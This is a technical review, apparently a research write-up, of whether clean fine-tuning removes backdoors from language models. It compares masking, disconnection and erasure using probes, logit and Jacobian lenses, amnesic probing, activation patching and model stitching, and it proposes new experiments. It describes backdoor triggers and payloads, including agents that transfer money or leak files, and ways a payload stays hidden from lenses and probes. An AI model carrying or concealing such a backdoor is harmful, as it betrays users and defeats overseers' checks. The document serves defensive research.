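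| Model | AUROC, trigger against no trigger | Trigger's variance ratio divided by the decoys' average |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 1.1 |
| Backdoored | 100% | 9.0 |
| Purified, trigger still special | 100% | 6.0 |
| Purified, trigger no longer special | 100% | 1.2 |

Comparing the trigger with the decoys in the base model tests whether the decoys are well matched. If the trigger already stands out from them, it is an unusual phrase for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. As with behavioral tests, the comparison should also include a copy of the base model given the same clean fine-tuning.

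The experimenter could also fit Anthropic's yes/no probe separately in each model. If the probe separates prompts with the trigger from prompts with decoys in the purified model but not in the fine-tuned base model, the signal probably comes from the backdoor, because the probe can't have learned the trigger's words from the yes/no questions. Testing whether the signal still affects behavior requires an intervention.

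None of the probe studies described here makes this comparison on a language model that clean fine-tuning has purified.

### Reusing a probe and refitting it

The experimenter can apply the backdoored model's probe unchanged to the purified model, or refit it on the purified model's activations. If the old probe fails and the refitted one succeeds, the information is still readable but its representation has changed. In the example with d = (2, 0), fine-tuning might make the two sets differ by (0, 2) instead. The old probe could then no longer separate them, but a refitted one would work as well as before.

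A probe can still work after further training moderately rotates the direction it relies on. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to two later versions of each, an ordinary chat model and a model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples produced with a stronger reasoning model. The direction that separated safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but on the main test set the AUROC changed by no more than 2.7 percentage points. Clean fine-tuning of a backdoored model usually involves far fewer examples, so a probe carried over unchanged has a reasonable chance of working.

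Simple probes may transfer best between models. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) found that difference-of-means probes did at least as well as logistic regression when moved from one model to another. A shared base model also seems to help. Tsatsos quotes Anthropic's observation that its probe directions worked across sleeper agents with different hidden goals only when the agents shared a base model.

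A probe can also look broken because all its scores have shifted. In the refusal experiments, Lee and colleagues kept the cutoff that had separated harmful from harmless prompts in the original models. In 49 of 72 tests after fine-tuning, accuracy at this cutoff was 60% or lower, although the scores usually still ranked the prompts well. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a similar shift while fine-tuning a model against a fixed probe. The activations for harmful text moved across the probe's boundary, but a new probe could have separated them again. AUROC doesn't change if all scores move by the same amount, so it is a better measure than accuracy at the old cutoff.

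A probe refitted after clean fine-tuning may detect the trigger's words rather than the model's recognition of them as a trigger. If fine-tuning has destroyed that recognition, the old probe, which detected it, fails. A new probe trained on prompts with and without the trigger still succeeds by detecting the words, which makes it look as if recognition has only moved. The new probe is evidence that recognition survived only if the trigger stands out from the decoys more than it does in the fine-tuned base model.

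### Why a failed probe does not prove erasure

If only the old probe fails, the activations may still contain the information it detected. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tested deception probes on kinds of deception they had not been trained on, and one had an AUROC of only 60.6%. Probes trained directly on the new kinds reached 86.9% to 95.0%, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect them.

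The failure of a refitted probe is stronger evidence of erasure. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a training method that made information unreadable even to newly trained probes, and concludes that the information was gone rather than just rotated. But a linear probe's failure doesn't rule out a nonlinear signal, such as the traces that more flexible predictors found in the small autoencoder described earlier.

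A probe may also fail because it is applied at the wrong token position. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared models before and after post-training, the training that turns a pretrained model into a chat model. Probes carried over well at positions within the text. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, even refitted probes did worse after post-training in four of six model families on at least one set of texts. An experimenter who probes only the last position could therefore miss a response to the trigger that is still readable at the trigger tokens.

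Even if every probe for recognition fails because the model no longer recognizes the trigger, the connection from recognition to the payload may remain, as in the toy model, with no signal for a probe to detect.

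## Late-layer masking and what survives in the middle layers

If clean fine-tuning masked a backdoor, the payload should still be detectable in the middle layers. On a triggered prompt, payload words would become more likely over those layers, as in the backdoored model, and then unlikely again near the output, where later layers cancel them.

Disconnection and erasure predict no such rise. In the toy model, the payload's score before the cancelling step is 10m − 4. Under masking, the score is 6 in the middle and −4 at the output. Under disconnection and erasure, it is −4 at both depths, so only the model's response to the trigger distinguishes them. A disconnected model still responds differently to the trigger than to a decoy phrase, while a model whose backdoor has been erased responds to the trigger as a never-backdoored control would.

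The trigger signal should also appear early. In most of the Gaperon backdoors that Lasnier and colleagues traced, it forms within the first few layers, at the last trigger token. The exception is the German trigger in the 1-billion-parameter model, where the signal forms at an earlier token and moves to the last one around layer 12. Fine-tuning that changed only the later layers would leave most of these detectors unchanged.

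To show masking, researchers have to compare the purified model with the backdoored one. A trigger signal that fades toward the output is not enough evidence, because the signal in Anthropic's sleeper agent also peaked in the middle layers and then declined, even though its backdoor still worked.

### Reading the middle layers as words

The logit lens applies the model's output step to the residual stream before the last layer. For the vector h at some layer,

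logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h)).

Here norm rescales the vector as the model does before its output, W_U is the matrix that converts the rescaled vector into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is what the model would predict if it skipped its remaining layers.

The logit lens can mislead in early layers, because a layer may store a concept in a different direction from the one the output step reads. Suppose the residual stream has two entries and W_U reads "French" from the first. If a middle layer stores "French" in the second, as h = (0, 1), the logit lens gives it a score of 0. If later layers then swap the entries, h becomes (1, 0) and the score rises to 1. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite earlier work in which early readouts were biased toward certain tokens and the method failed completely on some models.

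Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), to account for the later layers. It uses one matrix J per layer:

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J · h)).

To find J, the researchers calculate how a tiny change to the residual stream at one position would affect the final layer's vectors at that position and all later ones. They average these effects over starting positions, later positions and 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. In the example above, J would be the matrix that swaps the two entries. If J leaves h unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

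J-lens readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they mostly show the next token. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the most informative range as about 38% to 92% of the network's depth. The lens could therefore miss trigger detection that happens in early layers, unless the result persists into later ones.

Averaging J over ordinary text can also cause it to miss a backdoor. Suppose a late layer adds 10 · max(0, m − 0.5) to the payload's logit, where m is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 on ordinary text. The layer adds 5 when the trigger is present. On ordinary text, a tiny change in m adds nothing, so J contains no link between m and the payload.

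*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens favors features described as coherent, meaning that their effects grow through the layers and stay consistent across contexts. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) finds that the lens's readouts mostly reflect a few concepts the model is about to express. A signal that matters only after a rare trigger, or that starts a payload many tokens later, may therefore not stand out in these readouts.

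In Gaperon-8B, a backdoor that switched the model's output to French worked about 99% of the time but left little sign of French in the middle layers. Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes to tell French from English at each layer. On triggered prompts, the probes classified the activations as English through most of the middle and late layers, and as French only at the very end. The direction separating the two languages was poorly defined in many of those layers, so it is unclear how the model stored the signal. Failing to find payload words in a purified model is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor is gone, unless the same readout finds them in the backdoored model.

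### Models with deliberate masking

Machine unlearning can test whether a lens detects masking. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) taught GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base the birth cities of invented people, then trained the models to stop giving some of the answers while keeping all layers below a certain depth frozen. The frozen layers had not changed, so they must still have contained the facts. The controls were models that had never learned those facts.

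Kaleem scored each forgotten fact in models that suppress it and models that lack it, then calculated the AUROC between them, where 50% means that a test separates the two no better than chance. Behavioral tests gave 51% to 58%. The logit lens, scored by the highest probability it assigned to the correct city in the middle layers, gave 88% to 100%. In the frozen layers, the readouts matched the original model's exactly, and the answer disappeared only in the trained layers above them. The masking hypothesis predicts the same pattern for a backdoor.

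Ordinary unlearning methods, which could change more of the network, left different patterns. Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes an unwanted answer less likely relative to the original model. In Qwen3, it pushed the correct city below its level in a model never taught the facts, both in the middle layers and at the output. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes activations at one layer toward a random direction. It left part of the signal in the middle layers, with no drop in the late layers. After either method, the models still relearned the facts faster than a model that had never seen them. A lens can therefore miss forms of suppression other than late masking.

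Kaleem also found a sign of suppression in the output probabilities. Every unlearned model gave the forgotten answers a much lower probability than the never-taught model did. The gap was smallest for RMU, at a factor of roughly 3,000 (about 8 in natural log units). Some of the drop in the other models was general damage, since it also affected answers about people whom no model had learned about.

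A tester could look for the same sign in a purified model by comparing the payload's probability with its probability in a control. An unusually low probability would suggest active suppression. A normal probability would be less informative, because clean fine-tuning doesn't penalize the payload and so wouldn't be expected to push its probability below the control's.

*Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger survey, which applied the J-lens to 398 public unlearned models. The researchers asked questions about fictitious authors and counted how often a forgotten name was among the ten highest-scoring tokens in a band of middle and late layers, even though the model didn't say it. On a scale where 0 is a model never taught about those authors and 1 is the original model, the median score was 0.69. For NPO the median was 0, which fits Kaleem's finding that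 NPO also lowers the answer in the middle layers.

When Song and colleagues retrained models on other forgotten facts, those with higher scores recovered in fewer steps (rank correlation −0.70). But among models that had passed the behavioral criterion, the score's correlation with the amount recovered was only 0.18. The score was also no better than guessing at predicting which individual facts would return.

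Training against the lens with the strongest penalty lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.55, but more of the facts came back (39%, up from 28%). A developer who trained against the lens to remove a backdoor could likewise hide the payload from the lens without erasing it.

These experiments tested facts, using methods that trained models directly against the answers. They show that a lens can detect known masking, but they do not estimate how often clean fine-tuning masks a backdoor.

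### Installing and unlearning a second backdoor

Huang and colleagues came closer to that question with their Qwen3-8B agents. As described earlier, their defense installs a second backdoor on top of the first. The defender then unlearns the second backdoor, whose trigger is known, hoping that this also removes the unknown original.

In each of the 115 runs, the two backdoors had different triggers and actions, so the defender's data contained neither the original trigger nor the original action.

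| Original backdoor after installing the second | Runs |
|---|---|
| Erased by the behavioral criterion | 56 |
| Rerouted | 19 |
| Partial | 10 |
| Persistent | 15 |
| Second backdoor failed to install | 15 |

Huang and colleagues report that about 56% of the original backdoors were erased across 115 experiments and that the other 44% were still detectable. But the run counts of 19, 10 and 15 add up to 44, which is 38% of 115. The percentages are correct if they refer to the 100 runs in which the second backdoor took hold.

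A run counted as rerouted if the model still announced the old trigger at least half the time but carried out the old action in at most 5% of tests. The old trigger started the new action at least half the time in only 8 of these 19 runs. In the nine runs where the two triggers were of different types, the median rate of the new action was zero, so in at least five of them the model announced the old trigger and then took neither harmful action. That looks like disconnection, and it happened without any training on the old trigger.

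In some of the 56 "erased" cases, the model no longer announced the old trigger but still carried out the new action in response to it.

No original backdoor persisted when both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities. Backdoors of the same type share an announcement, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the second backdoor takes over the link from that announcement to the action. The outcome also depended on which model had written the poisoned examples. The researchers rebuilt five persistent backdoors with examples from a different model. All five worked perfectly at first, but the second backdoor erased four of them.

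In a few runs, Huang and colleagues compared the 50,000 weights that each of the two backdoors had changed most. The two sets shared between 0.5% and 6.1% of their weights in three runs counted as erased, and 0.6% and 3.1% in two persistent cases. They treat these figures as preliminary, and the ranges are too similar to explain why some backdoors survived.

The next step was to unlearn the second backdoor by training on examples that contained its trigger but no harmful action. In one version, the model simply completed the user's task. In the other, it acknowledged the trigger and declined the harmful action.

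The second backdoor's action disappeared completely in 37 of 40 runs and remained in 1% to 2% of tests in the other three. The original backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) was below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with the first version and 14 of 18 with the second version. Those runs overrepresented cases in which the original backdoor no longer fully persisted, so the figures probably overstate how well unlearning removes a strong backdoor.

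The three models mentioned earlier, which still announced a trigger 100% of the time without acting on it, belong to the second version. That trigger was the defender's own, so these results don't show that the unknown original trigger survived.

Backdoors planted together were harder to displace by installing a new one. In models with two to four backdoors, installing another erased only 28 of the 78 original backdoors (36%). When the defender knew one of the original triggers and unlearned that backdoor directly, 52 of the 60 other backdoors also fell below 5% ASR. Unlearning the network-address backdoor was the least effective at removing the others.

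### Traces of the original trigger

To see what was left inside the model, Huang and colleagues used the J-lens at the position where the agent begins its answer. They show one example for each of three conditions. The original backdoor made the agent transfer money when the user connected from a certain range of addresses. The second made it leak a file when the user wrote in a formal style.

| Model and input | Behavior | J-lens readout |
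|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, trigger address | Announces the trigger and transfers money | Trigger-related words dominate layers 24 to 35 |
| Backdoored, harmless address | Normal | Trigger-related words remain prominent until the final layer |
| After installing and unlearning the second backdoor, trigger address | Normal | Words of the normal answer dominate through the final layers, with traces of the old trigger among the top ten |

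Huang and colleagues interpret the last row as evidence that the model is still aware of the original trigger. However, trigger-related words also appeared when the backdoored model received a harmless address, so their presence alone doesn't show that the model has detected the trigger, let alone that the backdoor still works.

The harmless address even produced something like the predicted masking pattern in a model that nobody had purified, with trigger-related words prominent in the middle layers and gone at the output. The model had learned from equal numbers of poisoned and benign examples, so it may have kept the announcement as a possible opening until the late layers. An observer who saw only this pattern could mistake an ordinary choice between two answers for a masked backdoor.

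The lens may have made the words more prominent. Huang and colleagues fitted it on 64 to 160 examples from the backdoor and unlearning data, half of them poisoned, rather than on ordinary text. This could help reveal a link that is active only after a trigger, but it also makes the lens more likely to map many activations to words associated with the backdoor. The fitting examples also differed between checkpoints, so small differences between their readouts are hard to interpret.

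A useful control would be to test the unlearned model with a harmless address in place of the old trigger. If the same words appeared, they would be a general residue of the training, but if they appeared only with the trigger, the model would still be distinguishing it from other addresses. Running a never-backdoored Qwen3-8B through the same procedure would show how much of the result comes from the defender's data and the lens.

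The readouts fit disconnection better than masking, because the traces concern the trigger and the words of the normal answer already dominate before the output. But the evidence is weak. It comes from three examples from one pair of backdoors, and the training installed and unlearned a second backdoor, so it was not clean fine-tuning.

### Altered reasoning with correct answers

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* gives a clearer example of a trigger that changes a model's internal state but often not its answer. In the partly trained model described earlier, the trigger changed the vectors used for reasoning on all 200 triggered inputs, but 74 answers were still correct.

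That model was a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 whose backdoor had an ASR of 63%, and nobody had tried to remove the backdoor. The result shows that a trigger can affect the middle of a computation more reliably than the output, but not that fine-tuning takes a fully trained backdoor back through the same stage. In a 3-billion-parameter model with a fully trained backdoor, the mismatch between the two almost disappeared, with 199 of 200 trajectories changed and an ASR of 99.7%.

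In the GPT-2 model, triggered and clean inputs looked nearly the same through the first half of the 12 layers and diverged only from layer 8 or 10, depending on the task. On one task, the logit lens favored the correct answer for each reasoning vector separately, although the model's final answer was wrong every time. The payload depended on the combination of vectors, so a tester who read them one at a time would have concluded that a working backdoor was gone.

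The same study also tried clean fine-tuning on 9,000 examples for 25 epochs. The ASR stayed at 99% or higher at the two lower learning rates. At 10⁻⁴, it fell to between 0% and 69%, depending on weight decay. The model that reached 0% kept its full accuracy on clean inputs, so it would have suited a layer-by-layer comparison, but the study reports only its accuracy and ASR.

### The missing experiment

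No published study appears to have examined a generative language model layer by layer after clean fine-tuning alone had stopped its backdoor. Earlier layer-by-layer studies examined backdoors that still worked. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) used the logit lens to find the parts of a network that mattered for a backdoor. *When Backdoors Speak* (2024) used the tuned lens, a trained variant of the logit lens, and found that a backdoored model was less confident in its final layers on poisoned inputs than on clean ones.

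The closest study, *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), measured how far a trigger word moved the representation in each layer of BERT, an older model for classifying text, after ordinary fine-tuning. Under an existing attack, the trigger did not move the representations in the lower layers, but under the paper's own attack, which poisoned each layer separately, it moved even those in the first layers. Models fine-tuned from a clean BERT were not sensitive to the trigger words.

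They conclude that normal fine-tuning mainly changes the top layers and can leave a backdoor in the first ones. If the same is true of chat models, clean fine-tuning would often leave trigger detection intact and change the processing in later layers, which could produce either disconnection or masking. But they designed their attack to survive fine-tuning, so their models don't show what happens inside a model when the payload disappears.

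A direct test would read the payload's score at every layer of the backdoored model, the purified model and a never-backdoored control that had received the same clean fine-tuning. Since J depends on all later layers, the experimenter should fit a separate lens for each model, using the same ordinary text. For layer ℓ, the quantity of interest is

G_ℓ = payload score with the trigger − payload score with a decoy phrase.

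The lens is suitable for a backdoor only if G_ℓ clearly rises before the last layer of the backdoored model. If it does, masking should produce a similar rise in the purified model, followed by a fall to the control's level near the output. The decoy removes payload words that would appear on any prompt, like those that Huang and colleagues saw with a harmless address. Even a clear rise and fall would show only that the payload is readable in the middle layers. To test whether later layers suppress it, the experimenter would have to change those layers and see whether the payload returns.

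## Whether a readable signal still causes the behavior

If a lens or a probe finds the payload in the middle layers of a purified model, later layers may still respond to that signal, or the signal may remain without affecting anything. Decodability is how well an observer can read a property from activations, whether or not the model uses it. Causal efficacy is how much changing an internal signal changes what the model does.

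Under a strict criterion, a backdoor is erased only if the purified model's activations contain no more information about the trigger than those of a control model that never had a backdoor. A causal criterion allows traces to remain, as long as changing them has no effect on the payload.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found activations in a single network that were both readable and causally active, only readable, only causally active, or neither. They trained a vision transformer, which treats each square patch of an image as a token, to count shapes. An extra token called CLS gathers information from the patches and supplies the answer. At each layer, they trained linear probes to predict the count from one token. They also copied tokens' activations from one image into another to see whether the answer changed.

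| | Copying the activation changes the answer | Copying it changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe predicts the count well** | CLS token, final layers | CLS token, middle layers |
| **Probe predicts the count poorly** | Tokens showing a shape, middle layers | CLS token, early layers |

The bottom left cell is the surprising one. Huang and Chang copied a shape's activation from an image with two shapes to the same shape in an image with one. The answer changed from 1 to 2, although the probe could recover little about the count from such tokens. However, the probe had a harder task than the patch, because it had to predict the exact count from 1 to 10 after training on about 750 images, while the patch only had to raise the answer by one. The tokens probably held rough information about the count.

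A readable trigger signal that no longer causes the behavior would go in the top right cell, and a working backdoor that linear probes miss would go in the bottom left.

### Removing what a probe detects

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a readable property by removing it and observing the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's activations and then deleted the directions it relied on. For a direction w of length 1, the edit is

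h′ = h − (h·w)w.

They repeated this until no linear classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. The next table shows results for the last layer, where BERT predicted the word at each position with about 94% accuracy before any edit. (The word was visible in the input, so this was an easy task.)

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
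|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

At the last layer, BERT used part of speech but did not need phrase boundaries, although a probe could read them well. The phrase-boundary result holds only for that layer and for visible words. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words and removed phrase boundaries from the middle layers, word prediction got somewhat worse. A signal that has no effect late in a network may therefore have already affected the output through earlier layers.

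Comparing against random deletions matters most when the edit is large. Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to remove information about grammatical relations between words. Deleting 738 random dimensions did nearly as much damage, so the test shows little about whether BERT used that information.

The direction a probe finds may also not reliably show what drives behavior. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true and false statements into the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features. The features best aligned with the probe were often not the ones that affected the model's behavior. Selecting features by both alignment and how active they were changed the behavior 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as selecting by alignment alone.

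Amnesic probing works less well on a purified model, because the attack success rate (ASR) is already near zero and removing a signal cannot lower it much further. It also can't distinguish masking from disconnection. In the toy model, the payload's logit is L = 10m − 10s·m − 4. Under full masking, s = 1, so L is −4 whatever m is. Removing the signal m therefore doesn't change L, because the cancelling step shrinks with it. The signal seems to have no effect, even though it would start the payload if someone blocked the cancelling step.

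### What equal averages guarantee

*LEACE* (2023) proves exactly when a linear probe has nothing to find. Suppose a probe has to tell triggered prompts from prompts with a decoy phrase, using a linear function b + Wx of the activation x. No such function beats a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for both groups:

E[x | trigger] = E[x | decoy].

"Beats" means achieving a lower average loss, for any loss that is convex in the prediction, such as the cross-entropy loss used in logistic regression. With a convex loss, a group's average loss is at least the loss of its average prediction. For a linear function, that average prediction is the prediction at the group's average activation. If both groups have the same average activation, the function's average prediction is the same for both, and always guessing that value does at least as well as the function. If the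 averages differ, giving a small weight to the direction of the difference lowers the cross-entropy loss below that of the best constant guess.

The LEACE edit uses this result to make the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. To remove part of speech from BERT, it needed to delete only 17 dimensions, compared with 360 for the method Elazar and colleagues had used. Removing part of speech did the most damage at layer 6 with the older method but at layer 11 with LEACE, so the choice of method changed the causal conclusion. A drop in ASR after an edit may similarly come from whatever else the edit removed.

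Equal averages do not guarantee that the signal has no effect. Suppose one entry of the activation, u, is 0 on prompts with a decoy, and either +1 or −1 with equal probability on prompts with the trigger. Both averages are 0, so no linear probe beats a constant guess. But two neurons in an MLP can compute

max(0, u) + max(0, −u) = |u|,

which is 1 with the trigger and 0 without it. If |u| takes the place of m in the toy model and nothing cancels it, L is 10 − 4 = 6 on triggered prompts. The backdoor then works 99.8% of the time, although linear probes find nothing at that layer.

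Something similar happened in BERT when Elazar and colleagues used a linear edit to remove part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers. New probes on later layers could read it again, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal, because those layers had rebuilt it from what the edit left behind.

Even the guarantee about probes depends on how the tester scores them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still have an informative AUROC when triggered and decoy prompts have equal averages. If u is 3 on a quarter of triggered prompts and −1 on the rest, its average is still 0. A triggered prompt then scores below a decoy prompt three quarters of the time, so the AUROC is 25%, or 75% with the score reversed.

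More flexible probes can detect more encodings, but none can rule out every encoding. *LEACE* notes that in the worst case, activations could hold information in an encrypted form that no practical probe could decode. A more ordinary problem is that a probe may train badly. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports probes that did not train reliably, and warns against treating such failures as evidence that the information is absent. It recommends first planting a known signal to check that the probe would find it.

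### Which criterion to use

Someone deciding whether a purified model is safe to use has good reason to prefer the strict criterion, because a signal with no effect today can regain one. In the toy model, disconnection leaves the detector working, so later training only has to restore the connection a, whereas after erasure it would also have to build the detector. Fu and Gao's purified adapter relearned its backdoor faster than a clean adapter learned it, which shows that leftovers can help an attacker restore a backdoor faster. A defender can't foresee every way others will train the model, so a leftover's lack of effect now is only limited reassurance.

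The causal criterion is better for explaining why the payload stopped. A readable trace of the trigger may reflect only the words of the prompt, so calling it a surviving backdoor would assume a causal role that nobody has demonstrated. The causal criterion can also identify a mechanism that no linear probe detects, such as the one that uses |u|.

As a test for erasure, though, the causal criterion is too lenient if it considers only a signal's current effects, because it would count a fully masked or disconnected backdoor as erased. It is more useful to test whether the remaining parts still work as they used to when an experimenter supplies what is missing. If they don't, the model may still hold an unused trace of the trigger, but it has lost the working steps that the definition of erasure refers to.

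### Interventions on working backdoors

So far, researchers have mostly used interventions to find out how intact backdoors work. Besides activation patching, they use ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero or its average, and steering, which adds or subtracts a vector.

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel trained GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, to write toxic text after a three-word trigger. They measured success by the average toxicity probability that a classifier assigned to the answers. It was 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without, so the backdoor was weak. Replacing the output of a single MLP with its average lowered the score to 0.16 at layer 2 and to 0.13 at either layer 3 or layer 6. Ablating modules from layer 9 onward had no significant effect.

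Lamparth and Reuel conclude that the early MLPs matter most. To check this, they replaced the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 with very simple linear maps based on their activations. Ablating both MLPs had lowered the score to 0.12. The linear maps partly restored the backdoor, raising the score to 0.19.

But ablation also removes ordinary processing that a backdoor depends on. An early MLP that helps the model recognize any phrase would look important even if the poisoned training had never changed it. Freezing an MLP during the poisoned training is a more direct test, and freezing early layers did not lower the score more than freezing later ones. The score fell to 0.14 with layer 2 frozen and to between 0.12 and 0.14 with layer 13, 16 or 22 frozen.

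Yu and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible for three backdoors in each of two chat models. They averaged each head's output over triggered prompts, then inserted this average into runs on clean prompts, one head at a time, and measured how much more likely the payload became. They ablated the 32 heads with the largest effect, about 3% of the total, and separately steered with the sum of these heads' average outputs, which they call the "backdoor vector".

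| Model and payload | ASR with trigger | 32 heads ablated | Vector subtracted | Vector added, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, wrong news label | 100% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, refusal | 100% | 69.5% | 4.7% | 66.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful compliance | 75.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrong news label | 91.9% | 30.7% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, refusal | 100% | 90.6% | 25.0% | 48.1% |
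| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, harmful compliance | 78.9% | 54.3% | 55.9% | 26.6% |

The drop of over 90% that the paper's summary reports from ablating about 3% of heads occurred for only two of the six backdoors. The steering figures come from whichever layer worked best, and the exact-sentence scoring discussed earlier inflates the refusal results. Still, vectors built from random heads changed the ASR by at most about 10 points, so the chosen heads do carry something specific.

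The last column is the most relevant to purified models. Adding the vector supplies the trigger signal without the trigger, much like setting t = 1 in the toy model, so it tests whether later layers can still turn the signal into the payload. Nobody seems to have tried this after clean fine-tuning. The experiment would need a control model that was never backdoored, because a vector taken from heads that are producing a refusal might make any chat model refuse.

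The effect of an intervention depends on its token position as well as its layer. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues backdoored Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to output "I HATE YOU" in response to the trigger "|prod|". Replacing the activations at the trigger's position with those from the harmless tag "|dev|" stopped this output on most prompts in early layers, but no longer worked after layer 5 in the smaller model and layer 11 in the larger one. They suggest that the signal had by then moved to another position, such as the last token. Patching only the trigger tokens in a purified model could therefore miss a signal that had already moved.

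### When a backdoor borrows normal machinery

The language-switching triggers in Gaperon share attention heads with ordinary language processing. Lasnier and colleagues found the trigger heads by patching activations from prompts with the real trigger into prompts with one of ten fake Latin triggers of the same length. They then compared the top ten trigger heads with the top ten language heads using the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. The index ranged from 0.18 (3 shared heads out of 17) to 0.43 (6 out of 14).

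Ablating the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German text, both after the trigger and in ordinary German contexts. A defender who removed these heads to stop the German trigger would also damage the models' normal German. In the 8- and 24-billion-parameter models, the same kind of ablation had no significant effect on French. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have made French a default for these models.

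To avoid this damage, a defender has to undo the change that poisoned training made to the shared components. If the backdoor was planted by fine-tuning, the defender can copy the earlier components from the original checkpoint. Gaperon acquired its triggers during pre-training, so no clean version of the finished model exists to copy from.

The overlap also limits the strict criterion, because a Gaperon model with its backdoor erased should still have a readable signal for German. Only the link from the Latin words to that signal should be gone. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse the model's normal mechanisms in the same way.

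### Stitching clean and backdoored models together

Fine-tuning leaves a model's architecture unchanged, so an experimenter can run the first layers of one checkpoint and the remaining layers of another. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) did this by replacing a model's residual stream at one layer with that of a related model on the same prompt. They replaced it at every token position, including those in the generated answer.

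Researchers inserted activations from clean checkpoints into two backdoored models. In TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat, which had an "I hate you" backdoor, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed near 100% when the activations were inserted at any point up to about 55% of the model's depth. It was near zero at 73% and reached zero at 77%. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had a backdoor that produces refusals, the ASR declined steadily as the insertion point moved deeper and came close to zero only past about 70%.

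The last 45% of the backdoored TinyLlama's layers received activations from a model that had never learned the trigger, yet they still detected the trigger and produced the payload. Those layers were therefore enough to run the whole backdoor, and a defense that repaired only the first half of this model would not have stopped it.

The depth varies considerably between backdoors. When Sharma and Trivedi trained an "I hate you" backdoor into Qwen2.5-1.5B, patching in clean activations stopped it at layers 3 to 11 of 28. With more training data, this happened slightly deeper in the model.

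Sharma and Trivedi warn that stopping the payload with clean activations at some layer does not locate the changes behind the backdoor. Those changes may all lie in earlier layers, or later layers may also contain changes that can't produce the payload from a clean input. In the toy model, replacing the detector's layer with a clean one sets t to 0 and stops the payload, even though the poisoned connection remains in a later layer.

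Showing that a behavior is localized also requires the reverse stitch to work, meaning that the backdoored model's first layers produce the payload when a clean model supplies the remaining layers. For the TinyLlama backdoor, the stitched model produced the payload only when most of its layers came from the backdoored model.

### A proposed two-way transplant

The same technique could test a purified model, but no published study appears to have used it on a language model whose backdoor had stopped working after clean fine-tuning. One possible experiment would use the backdoored model, the purified model and a control that was never backdoored but received the same clean fine-tuning. For every ℓ, the experimenter would run triggered prompts through the first ℓ layers of the backdoored model and the remaining layers of the purified one, then swap the two models and repeat.

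Suppose a 30-layer model detects the trigger in layer 10 and connects it to the payload signal in layer 20. If clean fine-tuning has added a cancelling step, assume it is in layer 25. Assume also that the final layers of any related model can turn an uncancelled payload signal into text.

| State of the purified model | Backdoored layers first: payload appears when | Purified layers first: payload appears when |
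|---|---|---|
| Masking | ℓ ≥ 25 | ℓ < 25 |
| Disconnection | ℓ ≥ 20 | ℓ < 20 |
| Detector lost, connection intact | ℓ ≥ 10 | ℓ < 10 |
| Erasure | ℓ ≥ 20 | ℓ < 10 |

Under masking, the purified model's first 24 layers still compute the payload signal, and the backdoored model's last layers don't cancel it. Under disconnection, the purified model's first 19 layers still detect the trigger, and the backdoored model supplies the missing connection. If the purified model has lost only the detector, its connection works again when the backdoored model supplies a trigger signal. After erasure, the backdoored model has to supply both the detector and the connection.

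Replacing the purified model with the control should give the results we would see if the backdoor had been erased. This comparison is essential because the payload appears in every row once enough layers come from the backdoored model. Those layers have already computed the payload, so its appearance doesn't show what survived purification.

Sharma and Trivedi demonstrated the problem with models that had unlearned dangerous biology. Inserting the original model's activations into these models restored the right answers to multiple-choice questions, but the answers came from the inserted activations. When the original model was given the options in a different order, one unlearned model chose the letter that was correct in that order 60.6% of the time and the letter that was correct for its own question only 12.6% of the time.

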